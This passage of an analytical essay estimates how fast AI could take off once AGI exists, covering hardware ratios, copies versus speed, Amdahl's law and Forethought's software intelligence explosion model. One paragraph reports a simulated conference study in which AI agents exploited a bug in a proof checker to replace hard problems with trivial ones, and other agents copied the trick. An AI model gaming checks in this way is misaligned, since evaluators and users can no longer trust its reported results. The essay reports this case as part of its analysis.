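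A millionfold speed-up is far beyond such limits. If human speed is 50 tokens per second, the model would have to produce 50 million per second, or one every 20 nanoseconds. A processor completes 40 cycles in that time, which is half a cycle for each of the 80 layers. A model with 49 billion active parameters, like Mistral Large 4, would also need the combined memory bandwidth of about 700,000 H100s. Light travels only six metres in 20 nanoseconds, and nobody could fit 700,000 chips into a space that small.

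Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind list memory bandwidth and the links between chips among the possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence. They warn that moving data may become the main bottleneck as models grow, unless somebody develops a new kind of hardware.

Engineers have found ways around part of the problem. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer and puts memory beside the arithmetic units, so fewer results travel between chips. In 2025 it ran Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at about 2,500 tokens per second for a single user, eight times the speed that devrandom gave for the GroqChip. Developers can also use a small model to predict the next few tokens and the large model to check them all at once, which saves time when the predictions are right.

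How many times human speed this is depends on how many tokens a minute it takes to keep up with a person. English speakers say about 150 words a minute and read about 240, and a token is about three-quarters of a word.

| Human pace | Tokens per second | Speed-up at 2,500 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 3.3 | 750 |
| Reading | 5.3 | 470 |
| Working, at the rate assumed earlier | 50 | 50 |
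| Working, if the AGI needs long reasoning | 500 | 5 |

Thought has no agreed unit. Byrnes guesses that a token resembles a thought lasting 0.3 seconds, which also gives a speed-up of 750. But the lower rows are probably a better guide to hard problems, because today's models write out long chains of reasoning to solve them.

Models can take in text much faster than they can produce it, because the whole input is available from the start and they can process thousands of tokens together instead of one after another. According to Genewein and colleagues, today's models can take in several books in seconds. If that means three books of 100,000 words each in ten seconds, they read about 7,500 times as fast as a person.

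An AGI built like today's models might therefore read thousands of times faster than a person and think five to several hundred times faster. These speedups are far below a million, but even at 50 times human speed, the AGI would do an eight-hour day's work in under ten minutes and a 2,000-hour working year in 40 hours.

Running an AGI faster also leaves less hardware for copies. A chip that serves one user as fast as possible loses most of the saving from sharing memory reads between instances, so running one AGI at 50 times human speed can easily take as much hardware as running more than 50 instances at normal speed.

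### Whether a faster mind is a smarter one

An AGI that ran a million times faster might be no more intelligent. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats intelligence and speed as independent, so more speed alone doesn't count as more intelligence. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. By his definition, running a human-level AGI on faster chips doesn't make it AI+, however much it gets done.

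Chalmers thinks that emulated human brains (close computer simulations of real ones) running on fast hardware or in large clusters might produce AI+ much sooner than people could. He also says that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world. If the computer speeds up the minds and their surroundings by the same factor, they notice no change unless they can see the real world, which appears to slow down.

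If only the minds speed up, and not their surroundings, an agent has more time to reflect on each thing it observes, so its decisions should improve. But it gets less new information for each hour of its own thinking, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a limited amount of information. A fast AGI working with people would have the same problem. At 50 times human speed, it could do 50 hours of thinking while waiting an hour for a colleague's reply.

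Hutter also finds it hard to separate speed from intelligence. If two programs always give the same answers and one is quicker, it seems odd to call the quicker one more intelligent. But many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, so faster hardware improves the answer they have by any given deadline. Still, he points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, so speed can't be the whole of intelligence.

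Chalmers's definition is reasonable, but we can infer little from it about what a fast AGI could do. Suppose a capable person could solve a problem in 50 years of work. A mind that is 50 times faster but no smarter would solve it in one year, and anyone waiting for the answer may not care whether it came from greater speed or greater intelligence. If the problem requires an idea that such a person would never have, extra speed won't help. Nobody knows how many important problems are of each kind.

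#### What people outside would see

People watching the virtual society from outside would see it speed up until they could no longer follow it. Hutter expects them to record it at first and study the recordings in slow motion, falling further behind. Later their recording equipment would also be too slow, and they could measure only coarse statistical properties. The society might even look like random noise, because a perfectly compressed message is indistinguishable from noise and the society's members would have good reasons to compress what they store. The members could slow down to talk to people, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount of information. Hutter concludes that outsiders might never observe an intelligence explosion even if one took place.

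His argument assumes that computing power keeps growing without practical limit. With hardware like today's, outsiders would lose track of the AGIs because of the number of copies sooner than because of their speed. The earlier estimate for a whole fleet working with long texts was 70,000 instances. If each wrote 50 tokens per second, about 650,000 people would have to read without a break to keep up. The text would still be readable, so people could check samples or have other AI systems summarise it. That would become harder if the AGIs developed a denser code for talking to one another.

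### What a thousand copies can do

A thousand copies do a thousand times as much work only if the work divides into pieces that don't depend on one another. Translating a thousand books is like this, but research mostly isn't, because researchers wait for one another's results, try the same ideas without knowing it, and spend time keeping everyone informed. The number of pairs who might need to talk grows from 45 in a group of ten to 499,500 in a group of a thousand.

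A common way to allow for this is to assume that the output of N workers grows as N raised to some power a. If a is 1, doubling the workers doubles the output. If a is 0.5, output grows as the square root of N, so a thousand workers produce about 32 times as much as one.

| Exponent a | Output of 1,000 workers | Output of 1 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 63,000 |
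| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |

The choice of exponent makes an enormous difference. Economists who study growth often include such an exponent in their models, but the evidence for any particular value is thin. For example, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and other economists that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If crowding were the only cause, the exponent would be about zero, because 18 times the people produce the same rate of progress. Bloom and his co-authors conclude instead that ideas have become harder to find. Both may be true, and the figure isn't enough to tell how much of the decline in progress per researcher each one explains.

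Sandberg judges that 10,000 people working for one year are unlikely to achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten. That is compatible with any exponent up to 1. With an exponent of 0.5, the larger group would achieve about a third as much as the smaller one. So 0.5 is a convenient middle figure, and no one has measured the exponent for AGIs.

AGIs have some advantages over human teams. A developer can copy everything one instance has learned, so new workers need no training. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AGI chief executive who talks to every employee directly. This would remove layers of management that human companies need because people exchange information slowly. Both advantages should raise the exponent.

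But a thousand copies of one model may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. In human organisations, part of the benefit of collaboration comes from people knowing different things. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because developers give the same general model different instructions. They attribute much of the gain from these groups to doing more things at once, and leave open how much more intelligent than its members a group of near-identical models can become. The exponent for AGIs might be close to 1 for checking a large program line by line and close to zero for thinking of a new theory.

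### Work that nobody can hurry

Some work takes the same time no matter how fast anyone thinks. Cells need time to grow, and a medical trial that follows patients for five years lasts at least five years. Genewein and colleagues give two other examples, chemical reaction rates and the speed at which machines can move heavy objects.

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out the consequence in 1967 for programs in which only some of the steps can run in parallel, and his formula applies equally well to research. If a share p of a project is thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

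1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a ten-year project includes one year of physical experiments, thinking 1,000 times faster shrinks the other nine years to just over three days. The experiments still take a year, so the whole project goes 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would only make it ten times faster. Thinking ten times faster already makes the project 5.3 times faster, so a further hundredfold increase in thinking speed doesn't even double the pace.

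Experiments also reduce the advantage of a faster AGI over more copies. With an exponent of 0.5, a thousand copies speed up the thinking by a factor of 32 and, according to the formula, the whole project by a factor of 7.8. An AGI that ran 1,000 times faster would speed up the project by a factor of 9.9. For a project like this, it hardly matters that developers can buy copies more easily than speed.

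An AGI with plenty of time to think could cut the experiments to less than a tenth of the original time by choosing them better, running several at once, or replacing some with simulations. If it needed only a tenth as many, the year of experiments would shrink to five weeks and the limit on the speedup would rise from 10 to 100. Simulations can't replace every experiment, because nobody can predict a complicated organism or the weather precisely for long. Experiments in AI research run on computers, so more chips can speed them up, but they compete for those chips with the AGIs that design them.

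Amdahl's formula also weakens an old argument for a sudden takeoff, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose human designers double the speed of computers every two years, and AIs that run on those computers take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years, but the AIs then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the series somewhere. But if a tenth of each two-year cycle is factory work that doesn't speed up, the first ten doublings take 5.6 years instead of just under four, and every later one takes at least ten weeks. Doubling every ten weeks would still be extraordinarily fast, but the real share of factory work is probably much larger, since building a plant for a new generation of chips takes years.

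### Longer thinking and larger models

Quality superintelligence is the hardest kind to get from spare hardware. Extra chips can let a finished model reason for longer or make more attempts straight away, but to get a larger model, the developer has to train a new one, which takes months and may need more data or better methods.

Repeated attempts work very well when somebody can recognise a correct answer. If an AGI has a 1% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts give it a 63% chance and a thousand make success almost certain. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, the extra attempts are useless. Attempts by the same model also aren't fully independent, so if it fails once because it lacks an idea, it may fail every time.

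Genewein and colleagues are cautious about how much extra computing can improve a given system. They regard much of intelligence as a search for a theory that fits the facts or a plan that works, so in principle more computing gives better results by allowing more search. But naive search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, because there are far too many possibilities. Chess programs became strong when programmers found better ways to decide which moves to examine. Today's language models likewise plateau fairly quickly when they get more time to think.

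A larger model would also be slower on the same hardware, since it has more parameters to read for every token. Genewein and colleagues expect this to slow the growth of model sizes, because developers want models that can reason at length. A developer with abundant hardware could train a much larger successor, but that would be a new model rather than a better version of the AGI it already had.

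### Whether many AGIs make a superintelligence

Suppose individual systems stopped improving at human level and only the number and speed of the copies increased. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than at first. They write that "it seems hard to argue" that this would not be the step from AGI to superintelligence.

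By AGI they mean a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, a lower standard than doing virtually all the cognitive work a human can. They require a superintelligence to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to finish about ten times sooner. A group of instances can count as one superintelligence.

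A developer might have enough hardware for this on the first day. About 48,000 AGI instances could do ten years of work by 20,000 experts in one year, if each matches an expert at human speed, runs 168 hours a week instead of 40, and their labour simply adds up. If output grows only as the square root of the number of workers, it would take about 113,000 instances. The earlier estimates for a large developer were 70,000 instances with long texts and 2.8 million with short ones, so the first requirement is below that range and the second is near its low end. Running each instance a few times faster would reduce the number required, but faster instances need more hardware.

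The sum assumes that the AGIs coordinate as well as the experts, which they may not. Hutter, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, was less sure in 2012 that larger groups are smarter. He argued that adding minds to a society doesn't make any of its members more intelligent, though the society would invent more each year. It might also count as more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he didn't think this would obviously continue as groups grew without limit. He also saw no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is.

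The later paper shares several of these doubts. It leaves open whether groups could handle most research and development or only a fairly narrow range of tasks. It also discusses an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. For example, it says a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. A million copies might share this weakness, although the paper says a large enough group could still exceed human abilities in other ways.

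Coordination can also fail because bad ideas spread as easily as good ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. When the problems became too hard, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others quickly copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats. Human institutions developed referees, audits and courts over centuries, and a new population of AGIs would need something similar before anyone could rely on its results.

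These problems would reduce what a million AGIs could achieve, but probably not to what one could achieve alone. Human companies have the same problems and still do things that none of their employees could do alone. Genewein and his co-authors think large enough groups of AGIs would probably be superhuman, at least in how much they could do. That would not make any of the AGIs more intelligent by Chalmers's standard, but the group's output matters more than its members' intelligence for the pace of events after AGI.

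### Takeoff without self-improvement

Abundant hardware can therefore produce a sharp jump even if the AGI never improves its own software or designs a better successor. Soon after finishing one AGI, the developer can have a workforce as large as a city's. Genewein and colleagues compare this with human research, where the number of people working on Moore's law took decades to grow 18-fold. A developer could multiply its artificial researchers by 20 within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones.

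Consider a field with 1,000 human researchers, and suppose a developer sets 70,000 AGIs to work on it instead, at human speed and around the clock. With an exponent of 0.5, the larger workforce makes thinking about eight times faster, and the longer hours multiply that by 4.2, for a total of 35. Amdahl's formula then gives the pace of the whole field:

| Share of time spent on experiments | Speed-up | Time to make ten years' progress |
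|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 3.4 months |
| One tenth | 8 | 15 months |
| Half | 1.9 | 5 years |

Mathematics and some kinds of programming are near the top row, and much of medicine is near or below the bottom one. By this estimate, some fields would have a fast takeoff while others would barely change for years. The figures also assume that all 70,000 AGIs work on the same field. If the developer divided them among 70 fields of the same size, each field would get 1,000, and the speed-up without experiments would fall from 35 to 4.2.

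The jump would be largest at the start. If the AGI's software never improved, the workforce could then grow only as fast as the supply of chips, and each added AGI would help less than the one before. In the field that spends a tenth of its time on experiments, increasing the number of AGIs from 70,000 to 7 million would raise the speed-up from 8 times to just under 10 times.

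## How quickly scarce hardware can become abundant

More chips, cheaper computing and better software all raise the hardware ratio, and their gains multiply.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold and software efficiency at least threefold. The product is 11, which they round down to 10. Without the growth in investment, the rate is about 4. A ratio that grows by a factor of g each year takes

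ln(R₂ / R₁) / ln(g)

years to rise from R₁ to R₂. Suppose the first AGI arrives at a ratio of 0.1, and count hardware as abundant once the ratio reaches 100.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Time from 0.1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar only | 1.5-fold | 17 years |
| Software efficiency only | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Both, on a fixed budget | 4-fold | 5 years |
| Both, with rising investment | 10-fold | 3 years |

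The original version of the paper, from June 2026, illustrated the tenfold rate with a thought experiment in which 1,000 AGIs become 100 million in five years. The November revision keeps the rate but drops the example from its introduction. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that investment grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that now spends $10 billion a year on computing would be spending almost $1 trillion a year after five years. On a fixed budget, 1,000 AGIs would become about a million in the same period.

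The software factor may also be too high for this purpose, because it measures efficiency gains in training models, and running them may improve more slowly. At the low end of Forethought's earlier estimate, a threefold gain in training efficiency comes with only a 1.7-fold gain in running efficiency. The thousandfold rise would then take 3.7 years with growing investment or 7.2 years without it. But the price of reaching a given test score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as described earlier, which suggests that running efficiency has improved faster than this low estimate.

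MacAskill and Moorhouse use a higher rate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They multiply 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute by a threefold gain from better algorithms and another threefold gain from improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and tools, to get more than 30-fold a year. But this rate measures how quickly the best models improve, and a developer that uses its gains to build a larger, better model can't also use them to run more copies of the old one. For growth in the number of AIs the world can run, Genewein and colleagues quote the same paper's separate estimate of about 25-fold a year, which would take the ratio from 0.1 to 100 in just over two years.

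Even two years, the low end of the two-to-seven-year range, is too slow for a fast takeoff. But these rates come from a period when people did most of the research, and an AGI could do some of it.

### Research that speeds itself up

In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, without any additional chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AIs, or better ones, which do more research and improve the software further. But the AIs find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

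Researchers summarise the balance between these effects in a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total research doubles efficiency twice, making it four times as high. If r is 0.5, research has to double twice for efficiency to double once.

Suppose people have done one unit of research so far, and AIs now take over, at first doing one unit a year. Their yearly research is proportional to software efficiency, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AIs. For simplicity, efficiency rises only when total research has doubled.

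| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of research | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Gain in efficiency after all four | 256-fold | 16-fold | 4-fold |

With r at 2, the second doubling needs twice as much research as the first, but there are four times as many AIs to do it, so it takes half as long. With r at 0.5, there are only 1.4 times as many AIs, so the second doubling takes longer than the first. In general, each doubling of research takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Progress continues even when it slows, but the fourfold gain in the right-hand column takes more than seven years, which is slower than human researchers have managed recently.

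In the r = 2 column, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, much as in Solomonoff's argument about computer speeds. Since software can't become infinitely efficient, r has to fall at some point.

### A model of the explosion

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled this loop in more detail for Forethought in August 2025. Their simulation starts when AI takes over all research at an AI company. Thirty equally capable AIs replace each human researcher, and each AI thinks 30 times as fast as a person, so the research gets 900 times as much thinking. After that, the company adds no chips, so only the software improves, and nobody pauses for safety checks or legal advice.

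Software efficiency has a broader meaning here than in the simple example. An improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AIs would, even if it does so by making each AI smarter or faster. By this measure, software efficiency had recently been doubling about every three months.

The simulation draws its main inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
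|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel workers (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, p, plays the same part as the exponent a in the earlier table of workers and output. At the median of 0.3, doubling the workforce makes research only 23% faster. The value is this low partly because researchers also need experiments, which run on a fixed set of chips. Each doubling of software then takes

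2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes just over 11 days instead of three months. If p is 0.3 and r stays constant, the eleventh doubling takes about 3 days at r = 2.5, 8 days at r = 1.2 and 46 days at r = 0.6. This is much gentler than in the simple example, which ignored crowding and experiments.

In the full simulation, r also falls steadily as software approaches its ceiling, reaching zero there. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. The median distance is eleven powers of ten in training efficiency, so progress accelerates for a little under two of them and then slows.

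#### How good the estimate of r is

Davidson and Houlden based their median for r on computer vision, which has the best data. Training efficiency there doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the research workforce. They doubled this figure because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They lowered it to 3 because the supply of computing for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines to invent algorithms for. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 because software would be closer to its ceiling by 2030, which gave a median of 1.2.

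The result is close to the starting value only because large guesses in opposite directions happen to cancel. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps give about 0.6, and progress slows from the start.

That matters for the hardware ratio, which goes up only when the same AGI needs less computing. Forethought separately estimates r for running efficiency alone at 1 to 2, so it still considers acceleration fairly likely. But that estimate omits all three downward adjustments in the main estimate. If I apply them in the same proportions, the range becomes 0.3 to 0.6. Reducing the computing each copy needs would then not be enough to keep an explosion going, and the AIs would also have to become better researchers.

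#### What the 60% depends on

Forethought concludes that there is about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. A year of progress here means what hardware and software together recently achieved in a year. In the model, half of that progress comes from software, so software alone would have to advance six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one.

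The assumed initial speed-up would produce a figure of about 60% by itself. If progress jumped to a new pace and stayed there, with no feedback, any speed-up above 6 would be enough to fit three years of progress into one. The model spreads its probability evenly over the range from 2 to 32 on a logarithmic scale, and 60% of that range is above 6. Feedback changes which cases qualify. Fitting three years of progress into one takes about 24 doublings of software in that year. With a speed-up of 8, p at 0.3 and r fixed at 0.6, software doubles only about 12 times in the first year. With a speed-up of only 4 but r fixed at 2.5, the 24 doublings take about six months. The cases gained and lost roughly cancel in the total, so the 60% depends heavily on the size of the initial jump, even though r decides many individual cases.

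The feedback has more influence on the extreme results. The chance of three years of progress within four months is 21% at a constant pace and about 40% in the model. The chance of ten years of progress within one year is about 10% at a constant pace, after allowing for the cases where the ceiling is too low, and 18% in the model.

The initial speed-up is mostly a matter of opinion. Five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress by between 2-fold and 20-fold, and their average corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in software. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average came to 28-fold. The model's formula gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8-fold, partly out of caution and partly because weaker AIs would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

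Allowing time to retrain the AIs after each improvement hardly changed the model's results. Another version, which starts with today's AI and phases in the speed-up over five years, raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, probably because it also uses a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

### The loop needs abundant hardware to start

A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to meet the simulation's starting conditions. This is equivalent to 900,000 AGIs thinking at human speed. The hardware ratio must therefore be around 900,000 before the simulation begins, and higher if the company keeps some chips for experiments. A software intelligence explosion of this kind starts with abundant hardware and makes it more abundant, so it can't explain how hardware stops being scarce.

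The model's value for p gives a rough idea of how much AGIs would help at lower ratios. Suppose the company keeps its 1,000 researchers, each AGI does the work of one of them, and experiments get as much computing power as before.

| AGIs at human speed | Total workforce | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | Unchanged |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.2 times as fast |
| 70,000 | 71,000 | 3.6 times as fast |
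| 1 million | 1 million | 8 times as fast |

At ratios up to about 1,000, software progress stays close to its normal pace, and the growth rates given at the start of this section apply. By a ratio of 70,000, the AGIs do nearly all the research and the loop is well under way.

The ratio on the first day therefore matters a lot. A developer that starts with 70,000 AGIs, the earlier estimate for a large fleet working with long texts, could reach the loop immediately. A developer that starts with a single AGI and has a fixed budget might need about eight years to reach 70,000, at 4-fold growth a year.

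Once the loop is running, it could raise the ratio a great deal. Forethought quotes Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold gain in effective compute, equivalent to six years of progress at recent rates, might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The 30,000 AIs would become 30 million, thinking 120 times as fast as people. The ratio would rise 4,000-fold in total thinking without any new chips, and the rest of the millionfold gain would go into making the AIs smarter.

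#### Help from AIs that fall short of AGI

AI systems that can do only part of a researcher's job might speed up the early years. Davidson modelled this in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work, measured by economic value, to AI that could automate all of it. The report counts AI as able to automate a task only if there is enough hardware to run copies in place of everyone doing that task.

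Davidson's best guess was that the second stage needs 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as the first. If effective compute grew about tenfold every two years, the pace he expected from human research and investment alone, closing the gap would take eight years. In his best-guess scenario, where AI helped with the research, it took five. Across many simulations with different inputs, the median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years.

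Davidson also found that he could simplify his basic calculation by assuming that once AI can do a task, developers soon have enough hardware to run it everywhere. A shortage of hardware for running AI therefore does little to delay automation in his model. We would expect this if developers train AGI on huge fleets of hardware, but it would not hold for an AGI that reaches human level only through extremely long reasoning.

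### Experiments also need chips

Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. If the number of chips is fixed, they could do 900 times as much thinking but run no more experiments.

Forethought does include experiments in its model, but the formula it uses is generous. It multiplies the amount of thinking (L) by the amount of computing for experiments (C) and takes the square root. With both set to 1 at the start, 900 times as much thinking raises the total research input 30-fold, and enough thinking could raise it without limit, even on one chip. Suppose the research input is instead

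2 / (1/L + 1/C)

Then 900 times as much thinking raises the input from 1 to just under 2, and no amount of thinking could raise it above 2. An AI company that doubled its staff without buying chips could hardly tell which formula was right, because the input would rise by 41% under one and 33% under the other. We can therefore learn little about a 900-fold change from experience with small changes.

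Supporters of a software explosion reply that good thinking can replace many experiments. AIs could find bugs before a run starts, test ideas on smaller models and drop the hopeless ones early. Researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought that with a tenth of their computing, their progress would slow by only 40%, which suggests they could cope with much less. But for each hour of human-level thinking, the AIs in the simulation would have a nine-hundredth of the computing, and nobody has done research with so little.

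#### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Small experiments can't identify the best ideas if those ideas look unimpressive at small scale. James Tillman raises this problem in a Forethought podcast with Davidson, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* sets out the evidence.

The clearest case is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, it matches the quality of the older LSTM design with about 1/6 of the training compute. That fraction falls to about 1/28 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and, by extrapolation, to about 1/91 at the scale at which its inventors introduced it in 2017. The benefit of the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data also grows with scale. Compared with the rule it replaced, it makes no difference at around 10²⁰ FLOP but reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten or more in the largest training runs.

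Forethought takes these figures from a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which estimates that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. A developer that had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout would have seen only a 155-fold gain, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of that smaller gain came from the switch to transformers.

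A University of Chicago team's survey and small tests, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, support this view. The largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate, so researchers couldn't simply have discovered them on small models and scaled them up.

OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 shows how tight the limit might be. If the company set aside half its chips for experiments, and they ran at a third of their rated speed, they could do 570 training runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP every second, or 36 runs a year the size of Grok 4's (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each). A workforce of 900,000 AIs could run as many small experiments as it wanted, but would have to share the 36 large ones.

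However, the model already partly accounts for this. The step that lowered r from 3 to 1.7 corrects for the loss of ever-larger machines, and it cuts progress to nine-sixteenths of its former rate. Going from a 7-month to a 13-month doubling time is a slowdown of almost the same size, so applying the objection in full would count it twice. The correction could still be too small, because without the switch to transformers, progress at a fixed scale would have been far slower than a doubling every 13 months.

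Scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely. If some kinds of algorithm only become worthwhile on larger machines, a company that starts with abundant hardware may find many improvements that nobody has been able to try, and so get more from the loop than a company with scarce hardware. Forethought gives the example of an explosion that begins after training runs have grown to 10³² FLOP, when there might be many useful algorithms that would not have helped at 10²⁷ FLOP.

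Most of the gains credited to software might come from better training data rather than better algorithms, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. AIs can write and select data, but producing a lot of high-quality data also takes chips, so scarce hardware would limit more of the loop.

### Whether growth could last

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case against sustained growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold back a whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop any growth. He also argues that exponential growth in computing has often produced only linear gains in what machines can do, as in the chess ratings described earlier.

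The model accounts for some of this. Its parameter r already measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and when r is above 1, the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. The model also includes a ceiling to allow for limits. The number of copies can grow a thousandfold even if none gets smarter, so linear gains in ability don't prevent hardware from becoming abundant.

Thorstad's argument is stronger against the assumption that r will stay high. The estimates of r come from a few years in which the number of researchers, the supply of chips and the amount of data all grew rapidly. In most other fields, returns fall faster than they have in software. Genewein and colleagues describe AI progress as a race between exponential forces that speed it up and others that slow it down, in which a small difference in their rates decides the outcome. They warn that this difference is hard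 to measure early on, when a forecast would be most useful.

They also think self-improvement might fail for lack of a good test of whether a new system is better than the old one. Automatic tests have bugs that AIs can exploit, as the agents at the simulated conference did. AlphaZero could improve without human help because winning at chess is unambiguous, though even its progress eventually levelled off. No comparable test exists for general intelligence, especially for systems more intelligent than the people who would have to judge them.

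*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), named after the law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, questions whether automated AI research would lead to general superintelligence. AI companies have narrowed their efforts to coding and AI research, and success there need not carry over to everything else. This objection matters less for the hardware ratio than for superintelligence, because a reduction in the computing needed to run an AGI is easy to measure, provided that somebody can check that the more efficient version still does the same work.

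### What AI had done for AI research by 2026

By 2026, AI companies were already using many AI agents for their own work. Anthropic had roughly 30,000 running at once, yet found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This seems to be evidence against the model, since its simulation also begins with 30,000 AIs at a company with 1,000 researchers.

But those 30,000 think 30 times as fast as people and can do everything a researcher does, and nobody claims this for the agents of 2026. In the model, with p at 0.3, the workforce also has to grow tenfold to double the pace of software progress. Anthropic's agents could therefore have been adding several times the labour of its human researchers without doubling the pace. The finding does rule out a large speed-up from tens of thousands of agents that still depend on people, and it's a good reason to doubt that the loop will take hold well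 before AI can do the whole job.

The writer Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak for an intelligence explosion. This is compatible with Forethought's model, in which the amount of research rises in step with software only after AI has taken over all of the research. While people still do part of the work, doubling the number of AI agents doubles only the agents' share, and the human part slows the rest. Naam's estimate would be strong evidence against the model if the loop stayed that weak once AI did all the research. AI companies hold much of the data that could settle the question, such as how research speed depends on computing power for experiments.

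## Whether slowing AI development builds up unused hardware

Governments could delay the first AGI by restricting AI development, and companies could delay it by agreeing to slow down. Some people who worry about AI have argued against doing so because of the chips that would accumulate in the meantime. Their argument has three premises:

- Chip makers keep producing more and better chips while AI developers hold back.
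- Once the slowdown ends, developers use those chips to reach, very quickly, the level they would have reached without it.
- A sudden jump in what AI can do is more dangerous than a gradual rise to the same level.

If all three are true, it may be safer to build AGI early, while computing power is still scarce, than to wait.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that many people at the company thought an early AGI with a slow takeoff would be safest. Arriving early would make coordination easier and would probably slow the takeoff, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". In the comments on the forum post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, one reader found this puzzling because developers in 2023 could still have spent far more on computing, so a very early AGI would have had plenty of hardware to expand into.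 Another reader took Altman to mean that after a ten-year delay, an AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

Byrnes rejects the argument, but he describes a version of it about control in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. In this version, as chips spread to more owners, governments find it harder to coordinate once somebody knows how to build an AGI.

Delay alone doesn't make takeoff faster. A commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* imagines everyone on Earth hibernating for 20 years and then resuming where they left off. AGI would come 20 years later, but takeoff would be just as fast as without the delay. A slowdown builds up unused hardware only if it holds back software more than chips.

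Altman later tried to raise money for chip factories, and the same post puts OpenAI's computing deals in 2025 at up to $1.5 trillion. Critics took this as proof that he had never meant the argument seriously. One commenter defended him by arguing that new AI chips go straight into use, so developers discover problems as their systems grow. If hardware is the bottleneck, building chips faster makes AGI arrive sooner without leaving more chips unused when it does. But the faster supply would continue afterward and speed up the takeoff. Altman's spending is evidence about whether he believed the argument, but its premises could be true even if he never did.

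### Whether chips would keep accumulating
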